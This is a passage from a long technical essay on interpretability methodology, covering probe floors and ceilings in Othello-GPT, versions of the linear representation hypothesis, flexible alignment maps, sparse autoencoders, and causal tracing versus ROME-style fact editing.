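The floor, $\rho_O^2$, is the share of the variation in $T$ that the best possible predictor could explain from the simple description alone. The ceiling, $\rho_I^2$, is the share it could explain from the full input. The difference between them is the headroom, the range in which a score can show that the network has computed something beyond the simple description. Garg then works out how much of the headroom a probe recovers:

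$$\text{fraction recovered} = \frac{\text{probe's score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The fraction is negative if a probe scores below the floor. For categories such as black, white and empty, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variation.

In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg trained models on three increasingly detailed summaries of the moves. The most detailed one records, for each square, whether anyone has played there, who did and how long ago, but it ignores flips, as if no disc ever changed colour.

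| Accuracy | Black/white/empty | Mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Floor from the move number and the square's position | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Floor with the last four moves added | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Floor with the placement of every disc added | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe on the network | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Ceiling | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fraction of headroom recovered by the linear probe | −0.30 | 0.92 |

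The last row is calculated from the placement floor and unrounded figures. With the black and white labels, the linear probe did worse than a model that uses only who placed each disc, ignoring flips and the network. The probe's 74% accuracy is therefore no evidence that the network tracks flips. With the relative labels, the probe recovers nearly all of the accuracy that accounting for flips adds to the floor.

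The comparison is slightly unfair to the linear probe, because the floor of 0.80 came from a more flexible kind of model. A linear model given the same summary reached 0.76, which is still higher than the probe's score. Garg also trained linear probes on the summary and the activations together. Adding the activations lowered accuracy by 0.001 for black and white and raised it by 0.18 for "mine" and "yours".

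About 46% of the squares in Garg's sample were empty. If the linear probe recognised all of these, it got the colour right on only about 53% of the occupied squares, barely better than chance. We would expect this from the calculation with $r$ and $p$.

The floor depends on what the simple description includes. Garg notes that adding rough guesses about flips would raise the floor and so reduce the fraction that the probe recovers. A score below the floor also does not show that the network lacks the information, since probes on the same activations scored 74% with one set of labels and 99% with the other.

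The ceiling on a probe's score also matters, because the score can fall when the data contain less information. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, and probed them for the total precision of the evidence. On a different kind of data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered about the same fraction of the headroom on both kinds of data (78% and 82%), so the lower score isn't good evidence that the representation failed.

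### High scores need a floor as well

A passed test can be just as misleading. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent whether a statement is true. Two of their datasets consist of statements comparing the sizes of numbers. Garg found that a classifier given only the wording of these statements, without a language model's activations, could separate true from false with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99. A high probe score on those datasets is therefore weak evidence that a language model represents truth. A better test was to train on the number comparisons and test on Spanish–English translations, where the wording-only classifier scored 0.49 and the published probes reached 0.97.

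Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, a language model from Meta. The best probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98. Predictions from the wording alone scored between 0.92 and 0.98, because the conversations were written by language models playing users with those attributes. Garg adds that these conversations therefore cannot establish that the model represents its user, though this does not show that it lacks such a representation.

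### What the successful probe leaves open

The 99% for "mine" and "yours" is well above its floor, but the activations could contain another copy of the board. If so, a researcher might edit one copy, see no change in the moves, and wrongly conclude that the network does not use the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, checked for this at layer 5. They trained linear probes that reached 99.4%, removed the directions these probes used from the activations, and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance for three labels.

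Singh and colleagues take this to confirm that the representation is unique, but it is evidence only against a second linear copy at that layer, not against nonlinear copies or copies at other layers. The 33% figure is also oddly low, since always answering "empty" would have been right about half the time on the data in the other studies.

The form of the representation is less settled than the high score suggests. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe that has one vector for each square and one for each label, and combines them by multiplication. It scored 99% with a little over half as many parameters as the ordinary linear probes, and they could recover the ordinary probes' directions from it. The 192 separate directions, three for each square, may therefore come from a more compact code.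 The result also depends on how researchers define "linearly represented" and how complex a probe they allow.

Successful decoding does not always mean that the network uses the board. Hazineh and colleagues found that linear probes worked well even on a single-layer network, but editing that network's representation of the board did not change its moves as expected. Nanda and colleagues found that in the full-sized network, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Edits to the board still worked late in the game, so the network may combine the board with some simpler method.

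A stricter version of "represents the board" would require the network to treat two games alike whenever they lead to the same position with the same player to move. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite work by Vafa and colleagues showing that a version of Othello-GPT trained on real championship games fails this test. It can predict a move after one sequence and reject it after another that leads to the same board. The version trained on random games did not have this problem. Li and colleagues had also probed a network trained on championship games, and even their nonlinear probes misclassified at least 9.4% of board squares.

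## The allowed map from activations to concepts

With the black and white labels, linear probes on Othello-GPT failed and nonlinear probes succeeded, perhaps because the nonlinear probes computed the colours themselves. So the result of a test also depends on how complex the map from activations to concepts is allowed to be. Researchers have to set some limit, because if a network produces a different activation vector for every input, a lookup table from vectors to answers can recover any property of the input, including properties the network never uses. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task, as long as the activations preserve the input.

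The usual limits form a series, in which each class of maps contains the one before it.

| Maps allowed | What a failure refutes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | The concept has neurons of its own | It is a direction across many neurons |
| Linear maps | The concept has a linear subspace of its own | It is in a nonlinear code |
| Nonlinear maps of limited size | A map of that size can find the concept | A larger map could find it |
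| Any map | Nothing, because the test always passes | |

Giving the map more freedom makes a failed test refute more and a passed test establish less. This assumes that the researcher found the best map in the allowed class. Researchers usually look for that map by training, so a test can also fail because training missed a map that would have passed.

### Four versions of "linear"

Most tests allow only linear maps. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. This hypothesis can be formalised in at least four ways.

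- Reading: a linear probe can read the concept from the activations.
- Steering: adding a suitable vector to the activations changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.
- Adding up: an activation is a sum of directions, one for each concept, multiplied by how strongly each concept is present.
- One dimension: every concept lies along a single line.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give exact definitions for the first two and connect both to a third idea, that a concept is a direction shared by many pairs of words. They look at the last step of a language model, where the network has turned the text $x$ into a vector $\lambda(x)$ and has a vector $\gamma(y)$ for every possible next word $y$:

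$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)\big)$$

Suppose that the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" points the same way as the difference between "woman" and "man", and so on for all such pairs. Call this shared direction $g$. Then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\, \lambda(x) \cdot g$$

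where $\alpha$ is a positive number that depends on the pair. So $g$ works as a linear probe for gender. A steering vector $s$ has to meet a different condition. It must raise the reading for gender, so $s \cdot g > 0$, and it must leave the reading for any independent concept unchanged. If $f$ is the direction for French as opposed to English, then $s \cdot f = 0$.

The two vectors can differ even in a space with two coordinates. Suppose $g = (1, 0)$ reads gender and $f = (1, 1)$ reads language. Adding $g$ to an activation raises both readings by 1, so the output becomes more feminine and more French. Adding $(1, -1)$ raises the gender reading by 1 and leaves the language reading unchanged. A researcher who found $g$ with a probe and then steered with it would see the language change, and might wrongly conclude that the network has no linear representation of gender.

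Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, the word pairs lined up with a shared direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts. The researchers then calculated steering vectors from these directions. When the prompt was "Long live the", adding enough of the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king".

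These results concern concepts expressed as a choice between two words, at the end of the network. They don't show that the same holds in the middle layers, where researchers do much of their probing. Park and colleagues also found that most pairs of unrelated concepts are nearly perpendicular, given a suitable way to measure angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this pattern occurs almost everywhere, even where it should not, which would make it poor evidence for the hypothesis.

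Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that researchers often switch between them without noticing. Their example is a study of refusal, in which Arditi and colleagues estimated one vector and used it in two ways. They added it to the activations, where its length matters, and removed its direction from them, where only the direction matters. Both interventions worked, and Arditi and colleagues reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. If only one had worked, the failure would have counted against one claim but not against the other.

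### Weekdays in a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, and the months in another. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143.

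To check whether the models use the circle, the researchers trained a linear probe to read a day's position on it, replaced that position with another day's, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole layer. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

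The finding counts against the one-dimensional version, because a circle needs two coordinates. Under the definition Engels and colleagues use, these coordinates are not two separate one-dimensional features if no rotation of the plane makes them statistically independent or splits the feature into parts that never occur together. Real activations meet this condition only approximately, so Engels and colleagues measure how close each candidate comes.

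This result does not refute the other versions of the claim. A linear probe read the position, and an activation can still be a sum of features if some features are planes. Steering also works, but the vector depends on the starting day. The step from Thursday to Friday points 154 degrees away from the step from Monday to Tuesday, so no single vector can move every day to the next. The paper's title can mislead here, but a footnote explains that the features are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

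Later work suggests that the circle represents time less continuously than it first seemed. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation slightly towards Sunday, as if the position also encoded the time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B and found that they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Moving the activation around the circle hardly changed the hour that the model predicted. At an early layer, the model's behaviour stayed nearly constant around each day's position and changed quickly between days.

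If the circle is seven separate states, a defender of the one-dimensional version can reply that there are seven directions, one per day, and only one is active at a time. The defender would still have to explain the calendar order, but the case against the one-dimensional version is weaker than it looked in 2024.

### Tokens stored by size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) present a counterexample to a different version. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single vector as they go, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens. The smallest networks repeated 95% of the sequences exactly, and the larger ones nearly all.

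The researchers first hypothesised that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace. They trained a rotation of the final vector to find these subspaces, patched them between runs, and checked whether the network then produced the expected sequence. When this failed for the smaller networks, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and then a code based on magnitude. The table gives the share of interventions that worked, by the number of dimensions in the network's vector.

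| Hypothesis | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| A subspace for each pair of tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A size for each position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The code based on size works a little like decimal digits. Suppose there are two tokens, $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$, and the network multiplies the first token in a sequence by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. It stores "aba" as

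$$1a + 0.1b + 0.01a = (1.01,\ 0.1)$$

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the largest token, $a$, and subtracts it. That leaves $(0.01, 0.1)$, in which $b$ is the largest, so the network outputs $b$ next, and so on.

A linear probe cannot read the third token from this code. The two coordinates always add up to 1.11, so the first coordinate contains all the information, and a linear probe amounts to a single cutoff on it.

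| Sequence | aaa | aab | aba | abb | baa | bab | bba | bbb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Third token | a | b | a | b | a | b | a | b |

The third token alternates, so no cutoff separates the two answers. Linear probes also failed on the real networks of size 64, as did an ordinary nonlinear probe, but a probe designed to subtract one token at a time reached 98%.

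For the small networks, this refutes the reading version. It also refutes the idea that every concept has its own direction, since the same token has the same direction in every position. Somewhat surprisingly, it does not refute the steering version. Adding $0.01(b - a)$ changes the third token from $a$ to $b$, and the successful intervention in the experiment was a learned form of this.

The failure in the first row could have come from the search for a rotation. Csordás and colleagues checked this by running the same search on networks of the same size that they had trained without feeding each output back in as the next input. The search succeeded on those networks, so it can find linear subspaces in small networks when they exist.

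The result refutes only the strong claim that networks always use directions. The networks were tiny and weren't transformers. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no one had yet found a variable that a pretrained language model both stores nonlinearly and uses. In the largest network (the last column of the table), the linear hypothesis scores 1.00 and the size hypothesis 0.94, so passing an intervention test does not show which of the two codes the network uses.

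### Probes that learn the task themselves

A more flexible map may find a code that linear maps miss, but it may also compute the concept itself rather than read it from the activations. Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to measure how much the map, or probe, can learn on its own. In their main example, part-of-speech tagging, a probe labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever that word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

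They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task, and its score on the control task shows that it could have got most of its accuracy by memorising. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer.

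Barez and colleagues take low selectivity to mean that nobody can tell whether the probe used the relevant structure or something else. Low selectivity does not show that the network lacks the concept. Control tasks serve a different purpose from Garg's floor, which measures how well one could do without the network's activations.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of Hewitt and Liang's control task. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises each word's tag, so the two tasks are not hard in the same way. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels with the probe's help. A probe that has to memorise a lot then scores worse,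 and no separate control is needed.

A control is useful only if it targets the shortcut the probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Early positions succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, so they detected more than position.

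### Any algorithm can fit any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that intervention tests also have this problem, even though they check what the network does rather than what a probe can learn. The paper studies interchange interventions with a trained alignment map, which converts an activation vector into new coordinates before the swap and back into an activation afterwards. If the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five assumptions.

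1. The inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The 16 pairs of base and source for XOR show roughly why this works. By the second assumption, the map can identify the input that produced an activation, so it can use one coordinate to record the source and another to record the base. In 12 of the 16 pairs the source and the base differ, so the swap creates a combination of coordinates that no real input produces. The map may send such a combination to any activation, and by the third assumption there is always one that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. In the other four pairs, the swap changes nothing and the network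 gives its ordinary answer, which is correct by the fifth assumption. The map therefore passes all 16 tests, whatever the algorithm's intermediate steps are.

Unlike the theorem, the experiments also covered networks that don't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tried to align Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters with an algorithm for the task about John, Mary and the milk. With a nonlinear map, the alignment was perfect even for untrained models with random parameters. On a simpler task, comparing two pairs of objects, the most complex map scored over 80% on an untrained network.

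A flexible map can also make an apparent finding disappear. With linear maps, the fit on the simpler task got much worse in the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer stored the variables there in the same form. But the fit was nearly perfect in every layer when the maps were nonlinear.

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. One of the algorithms in the simpler task begins by copying the first object, and its score stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the activations contained the object's identity but the nonlinear map was too small to use it. So a test can fail because the map is too small, even when nonlinear maps are allowed.

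Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem a dilemma. If any map is allowed, the claim can't fail, so passing the test is no evidence for it. Restricting the map makes failure possible, but a failure refutes only the statement that some map of the allowed kind fits. Rejecting the claim itself also requires assuming that, if the claim were true, the network would have used a code that such a map could read.

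### Choosing a limit

Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case, using linear maps if there is reason to believe that the relevant features are linear and otherwise accepting some trade-off between a map's complexity and its accuracy. Their results also contain two checks that any researcher can run.

One option is to test the map on new material. The nonlinear map did badly when the names in the test sentences had not appeared in the training sentences, as a lookup table would.

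The other is to try the same class of maps on an untrained network. If the algorithm fits the untrained network too, a fit on the trained one is no evidence. For the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training, including the start, while the fit of a linear map improved roughly as the model learned the task. This makes linear maps look like the better choice, but Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot turn that intuition into a formal argument.

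*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* compares the problem to one raised by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that, on a loose enough definition of "implements", almost any physical object implements almost any computation. The paper defines "implements" relative to a class of allowed translations, chosen according to the explanation's purpose. It also lists three conditions for saying that something represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and it can get the property wrong. The third condition gives a reason to exclude lookup tables, because a map that works out the right value from the input would return that value even when the network had made a mistake.

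Linear maps have a problem of their own, however. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that they too can produce a false match. Their example starts with a network that correctly writes "is" after "The man next to the counter" and after "The woman next to the counter". Add a neuron that records gender but has no outgoing connections, so that it cannot affect anything. Describe each activation by two numbers: the gender neuron, at −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and a direction that controls the verb, at −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural. (The values for the verb are invented.)

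$$\text{man} = (-1,\ -0.5), \qquad \text{woman} = (1,\ -0.5)$$

Now suppose the alignment map uses the diagonal direction between the two. Patching along the diagonal from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence adds $(1, 1)$, which gives $(0, 0.5)$. The second number is now positive, so the network writes "are". The test wrongly suggests that the network uses gender to choose the verb, because the map has combined two unrelated directions.

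The researchers found such features in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that high accuracy under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account. If linear maps sometimes create spurious matches, they make a test easier to pass, so failing it is slightly stronger evidence against the claim.

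### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and alignment maps look for a concept that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a list of candidate features from the activations alone, and it has one version of the linear hypothesis built in. It tries to rebuild each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - D\,\text{ReLU}(Ex) \rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active features})$$

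where $E$ calculates how strongly each feature is present, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the columns of $D$ are the directions, and $\lambda$ sets the price of using another feature. In practice, researchers replace the count with a smoother penalty that is easier to train on. The method therefore assumes that activations are sums of directions and that only a few directions are active at a time.

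In March 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it was giving research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results. Sparse autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline on one practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, cite this as part of a longer record of failure, which they attribute to "a flawed foundational assumption" that a network's reasoning consists of specific processes people can grasp. They argue that a large model's parameters take up terabytes, so nobody should expect to summarise its behaviour in a paragraph without losing the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

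This is much broader than the claim tested with sparse autoencoders. The prediction that a sparse autoencoder will detect harmful intent well depends on at least four assumptions: activations are sums of directions, few directions are active at once, harmful intent is one of those directions, and training finds it. The failure shows that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, or that the comparison was a poor test. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves offer two possible explanations for the trouble with sparse autoencoders. One is that some concepts are spread too widely across the network. The other, which is the only one that supports their verdict, is that the network doesn't work with neat human concepts at all.

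Defenders of sparse features can blame the training instead. Training optimises for reconstructing the activation, not for finding concepts that matter to people. If harmful intent is rare and changes the activation only a little, leaving it out barely increases the error. Yao and colleagues add that the squared error depends on the scale of each coordinate, so stretching the coordinates of the same data can produce a different dictionary.

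The weekday circle shows how the autoencoder's training can hide a feature that is there. Describing a point on a circle with two directions usually incurs the penalty twice. Engels and colleagues argue that the autoencoder will tend to learn many similar directions around the circle instead, each active for a small part of it. Inspecting these directions one by one would not reveal the circle, but the researchers found it by grouping similar directions. They then used the plane from the autoencoder to change Mistral's answers. At layer 8, where they had trained the autoencoder, the plane worked slightly less well than a purpose-built probe, with an average logit difference of −2.01 against −2.58 (lower is better). At layer 6, the plane still reached −2.32, while the probe had almost no effect.

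A reader's comment under Hendrycks and Hiscott's article describes something similar in a small Llama model fine-tuned on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. Of 15 features specific to the fine-tuning, 13 had almost no effect on the model's predictions when removed. Three of the five groups of features that were active together had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. This is an informal report on one model, but it also suggests that single directions may be the wrong unit.

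These examples show that the built-in assumption can fail in part. Activations could be sums of features even though many features need more than one direction, and a network could have sparse linear features that people have no words for. The examples are not evidence that sparse autoencoders can detect harmful intent, since nobody tested that in them.

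## From claim to prediction: where a fact is stored and where it can be edited

A well-known prediction about where to edit facts depended on more than the claim behind it, as did the prediction that sparse autoencoders would detect harmful intent. A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must get the answer from its parameters, because it isn't in the prompt. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the parameters responsible. Others later used their method to predict where to edit each fact, and the prediction failed.

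### Causal tracing

Their method, causal tracing, is a form of patching with three kinds of run.

1. Clean run: the network reads the prompt, and the researcher saves every activation.
2. Corrupted run: the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer.
3. Restored run: the researcher repeats the corrupted run but puts back one saved activation, at one layer and one token position.

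The researcher does a restored run for every layer and position. The effect of an activation is the amount by which it raises the probability of the right answer:

$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring several neighbouring layers at once at that token recovered up to 6.6 points for MLP outputs and only 1.6 for attention outputs. The forum post *But is it really in Rome?* points out that tracing with ten restored layers does not single out any one of them.

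The verbal claim drawn from this is that mid-layer MLPs store facts. On this account, the middle MLPs receive a representation of the subject at its last token and output what the network has memorised about the subject. Attention in later layers then copies that information to the end of the prompt.

### An editing method built on the claim

Meng and colleagues tested the claim with an editing method called ROME, for rank-one model editing. It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory that turns a key $k$ into a value $v = Wk$. (These are not the keys and values of attention.) To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researcher records the key $k_*$ that the MLP produces for "Space Needle", searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the network answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to

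$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ cancels the fraction and leaves $v_*$. For any other key, the output moves by a multiple of $v_* - Wk_*$, and the multiple is small if that key has little in common with $k_*$. Facts about other subjects therefore mostly stay as they were.

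Averaged over many facts, edits carried over to rewordings best when made at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. The researchers took this as confirmation that the middle MLPs store facts. A successor, MEMIT, spreads the edit over several layers, also chosen with the help of tracing.

### The test on individual facts

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether tracing a particular fact helps to decide where to edit it. They used GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it completes correctly. The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each fact with a false alternative. The researchers traced every fact, edited it with ROME at nine different layers, and scored each edit by

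$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer that the edit is meant to insert.

At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects had slightly lower rewrite scores (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers there was almost no correlation. In regressions, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

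These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little left to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects how badly edits did at the last layer. But the result was similar for success on reworded prompts, a score with more room to vary. There, the layer explained 27.9% of the variation and tracing added 2.4 points. The original result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

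Tracing and editing agreed in Meng and colleagues' averages but not fact by fact. An invented example with two facts shows how this can happen.

| | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing effect, fact A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Tracing effect, fact B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Average tracing effect | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Edit score, either fact | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The average tracing effect and the edit score both peak at layer 6. But tracing each fact separately would lead us to edit fact A at layer 5 and fact B at layer 7, and both edits would do worse than edits at layer 6.

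### Four more editing tasks

Inserting a false answer differs from tracing in several ways, so Hase and colleagues added four tasks, some closer to tracing. They tried all five tasks with four methods: ROME, MEMIT, and ordinary fine-tuning of either one layer or five, with a limit on how far each weight could move. Their example prompt is about the Autonomous University of Madrid, which is in Spain. The choice of layer explains some of the variation in rewrite scores. The last column gives the most additional variation that tracing explained with any of the four methods.

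| Task | Prompt | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Ordinary | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Ordinary | Make the answer from the corrupted run more likely | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Ordinary | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Ordinary | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Noise on the subject | Make "Spain" more likely | 3.2 points |

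Tracing results were noticeably related to editing success only for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where they added 2.7 percentage points to the explained variance for one layer and 3.2 for five. With ROME and MEMIT, they added 0.3 and 0.9. The choice of layer alone explained about 61% of the variance on average across the twenty combinations of task and method in the appendix (the main text gives 58.5%). Even for Fact Forcing, editing every fact at the same early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

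Fact Forcing has little practical use, but it is almost the same task as a restored run because both have the same noisy prompt and the same goal. It differs from Fact Amplification only in that its prompt is noisy. Tracing therefore seems slightly informative about how to repair a damaged prompt, and less so about how to change the answer to an intact one.

### The missing premise

Written out in full, the argument from tracing to editing has four premises.

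1. Restoring the MLP outputs around layer $\ell$ brings back fact F more than restoring those around any other layer.
2. If so, the MLP weights around layer $\ell$ store F.
3. The best place to edit a fact is the place that stores it.
4. The editing method works properly at every layer, and the score measures how well an edit worked.

It follows that edits to F should work best around layer $\ell$. The first premise is a measurement, and the fourth premise is unlikely to be false because the test used four editing methods and several scores. That leaves the second and third, and we cannot tell from the failed prediction which of them is false.

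The third premise usually goes unstated. Hase and colleagues call it a reasonable assumption and find it behind much earlier work. Meng and colleagues relied on its converse when they treated successful edits as evidence of storage. But their conjecture that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well gives a reason to doubt the premise. If so, an editor could write a new fact into one middle layer while the old one was stored in another, and tracing the old fact would not help in choosing which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues offer nearly the same explanation for their result: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

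The failure could mean that tracing does not find storage, that storage does not determine where editing works, or that "stored" has no single formal meaning. The best way to distinguish these explanations would be to train a fact into one known layer, say layer 12, and then trace it and edit it. If tracing peaked at layer 5, it would have missed the storage. If tracing peaked at layer 12 but edits at layer 5 worked just as well, storage would not determine where editing works. If reasonable tests disagreed about whether layer 12 stored the fact at all, researchers would have to say which test they meant by "stored".

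### Does tracing find storage?

Tracing restores activations, but a claim about where a fact is stored concerns weights. A restored activation could recover the answer because it contains the fact, or because it identifies the subject well enough for later layers to retrieve the fact. Meng and colleagues addressed this by restoring activations while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring them in higher layers kept most of its effect. The MLPs in between are therefore essential to recovering the answer, although their role could still include identifying the subject.

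*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) separates the stage where a network looks up a fact from the later stage where it extracts the answer. Tracing can pick out components from either stage, because it scores them by their effect on the output. The paper hypothesises that edits at the lookup stage are more robust, because an edit at the later stage may leave the fact in the residual stream, where someone could extract it another way.

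*SCAN* (2026), which uses another method of locating facts, places about half of the important components at the last token in Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B. This only partly conflicts with causal tracing, which also shows strong effects at the end of the prompt, where the network produces its answer.

Networks with facts in known places now exist, but they do not settle the question. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained the personal details of invented people into OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and let the text about each group update only its own 5% of the eligible weights, chosen at random across almost all layers. Tracing therefore has no single layer to find. The same training method could confine a fact to one layer, which would make the experiment with layer 12 possible.

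### Does storage determine where editing works?

The evidence against the third premise is stronger. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness, not single facts, in Alpaca-7B. Earlier work had used probes to choose 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and adding a vector to their outputs made the answers more truthful. The same kind of edit did much less at random heads, so the chosen heads seemed special. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads often did just as well, which showed that the earlier difference had come from a weak editing method. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, though none of the five had scored well with a probe.

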